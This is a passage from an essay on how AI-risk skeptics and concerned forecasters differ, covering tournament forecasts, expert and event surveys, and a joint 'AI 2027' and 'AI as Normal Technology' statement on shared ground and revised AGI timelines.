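The conversations were better at identifying where the groups disagreed. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic said 2450. When the question about AI catastrophe covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a collapse in human well-being, the median probabilities were 40% for the concerned and 30% for the skeptics. Much of the original gap was about timing and what counts as a catastrophe. The possibility that a few people might survive did not explain all of it, since the concerned gave a median probability of 32% that AI would kill more than 60% of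 humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the skeptics gave 1%.

The two groups based these forecasts on different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and they were more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps. Distrust of such arguments recurs in reactions to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for offering parables and analogies instead of evidence.

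This comes close to principled disagreement, though nobody tested whether either group could predict the other's answers to new questions.

### Familiarity and first impressions

Field's survey, by contrast, seems to show that people are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or better. Among those who knew the idea of scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

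Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement, but the correlations were weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and some respondents worked on AI safety. Field gave each participant one of four short readings, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news story, and found no clear effect on their beliefs. Knowing a term falls well short of fluency in the framework it belongs to, and the survey's response rate was about 10%.

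A public event at Harvard in March 2026 had a larger effect. Nate Soares talked about his book for 13 minutes and then answered questions for about 50. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put counterarguments to him on stage. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys in which attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who completed both the before and after surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

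| How much they already knew | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The more people already knew about the subject, the less they changed their estimates. Only two of the self-described experts changed theirs, too few to show that the talk made experts less worried. Before the talk, people who knew more were not detectably more or less worried, which does not fit the idea that learning about the subject makes people more worried. But everyone there had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so they may not have been typical.

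The study had no control group, and the speaker was one of its two authors. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with him, though they answered anonymously. If the newcomers did change their minds, they did so because they heard a case for the first time, not because they learned a framework, which takes longer than an hour. Kestin could hold the same event with Narayanan as the speaker to find out how much the result depends on which case people hear. If newcomers then became much less worried, the change in opinion at either event would be weak evidence about AI.

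### A statement both sides could sign

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that written rebuttals mostly fail. Alexander, for example, treats recursive self-improvement as a crux and was surprised that they had hardly discussed it. They had said little about it because they think the obstacles to powerful AI lie largely outside the technology, where better software can't remove them. The *AI 2027* team asks what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045 and regards the lack of a detailed answer as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios are meaningful only within the other worldview. They had held eight to ten moderated conversations in about a year and report that these work better, because each side can ask what the other means.

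In July 2025 members of both camps met for a two-day workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. This was a stricter check on understanding than the 2023 survey, because each side could strike out any sentence that misdescribed its views.

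*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) first defines "strong AGI" as something like "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and cheaper. Given that definition, the *AI 2027* side agrees that AI will broadly remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next decade, but the two sides disagree about whether it will. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because a system would have to learn from the real world, and that takes time.

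Both sides also accepted that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that a secret, rapid improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous. They support outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. Neither side had to change its worldview to sign because, as in Galison's trading zones, they can want the same rule for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions that can adapt to harms nobody has predicted, while *AI 2027* seeks warning of an intelligence explosion.

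### What events have changed since

AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected in 2022 and 2023. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters gave only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that later occurred.

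The experts were closer, but this gives only limited support to their view of extinction, because Rosenberg and colleagues had found that progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux for either group. A skeptic can admit to having been wrong by ten years about mathematics and still think that killing everyone is hard. The METR question has a deadline of 2030, so a negative answer, which would reassure the concerned participants, cannot come before then.

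Both camps have also had to reckon with events since they published in April 2025. By November of that year, three of the *AI 2027* authors had moved back the year by which they thought strong AGI as likely as not:

| Author | April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

This brought them slightly closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's position, but they attributed the change to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, not to anything they had learned from the other side.

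The two camps also made some forecasts together. In November 2025 they all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By March 2026, Kestin and Soares could point to AI systems making novel contributions to theoretical physics, though they did not say how much people had helped. If the forecast turns out to be wrong, the two camps will have shared the mistake, however well they understood each other.

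Narayanan and Kapoor have said that a new breakthrough in capabilities should not count against them, because their argument is about how slowly society absorbs technology. But they do accept some tests. According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. In the joint statement, he and Kapoor also acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens, although they had denied that it was a crux for them. In June 2026 they still described AI in their newsletter as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". A critic who replied to them that year, in *AI is not normal technology*, found that his own reply largely repeated Alexander's objections with newer evidence.

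Individuals have changed their views more than the camps have. Yudkowsky originally wanted to speed up the creation of superintelligence but, Samuel reports, changed his mind after studying AI more closely and concluding that nobody was close to knowing how to steer it. One concerned participant in the 2023 study moved the other way, lowering their risk estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because a shift in public opinion had made a slowdown or halt in AI research seem more likely.

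Neither the participant nor Yudkowsky switched worldviews. The participant lowered their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, partly because people seemed readier to prevent one, but still thought it quite likely. Yudkowsky stopped believing that the makers of machines far more intelligent than humans knew how to control them. He still believed such machines could exist, and he still thinks humanity will need them to settle other solar systems before the sun dies.
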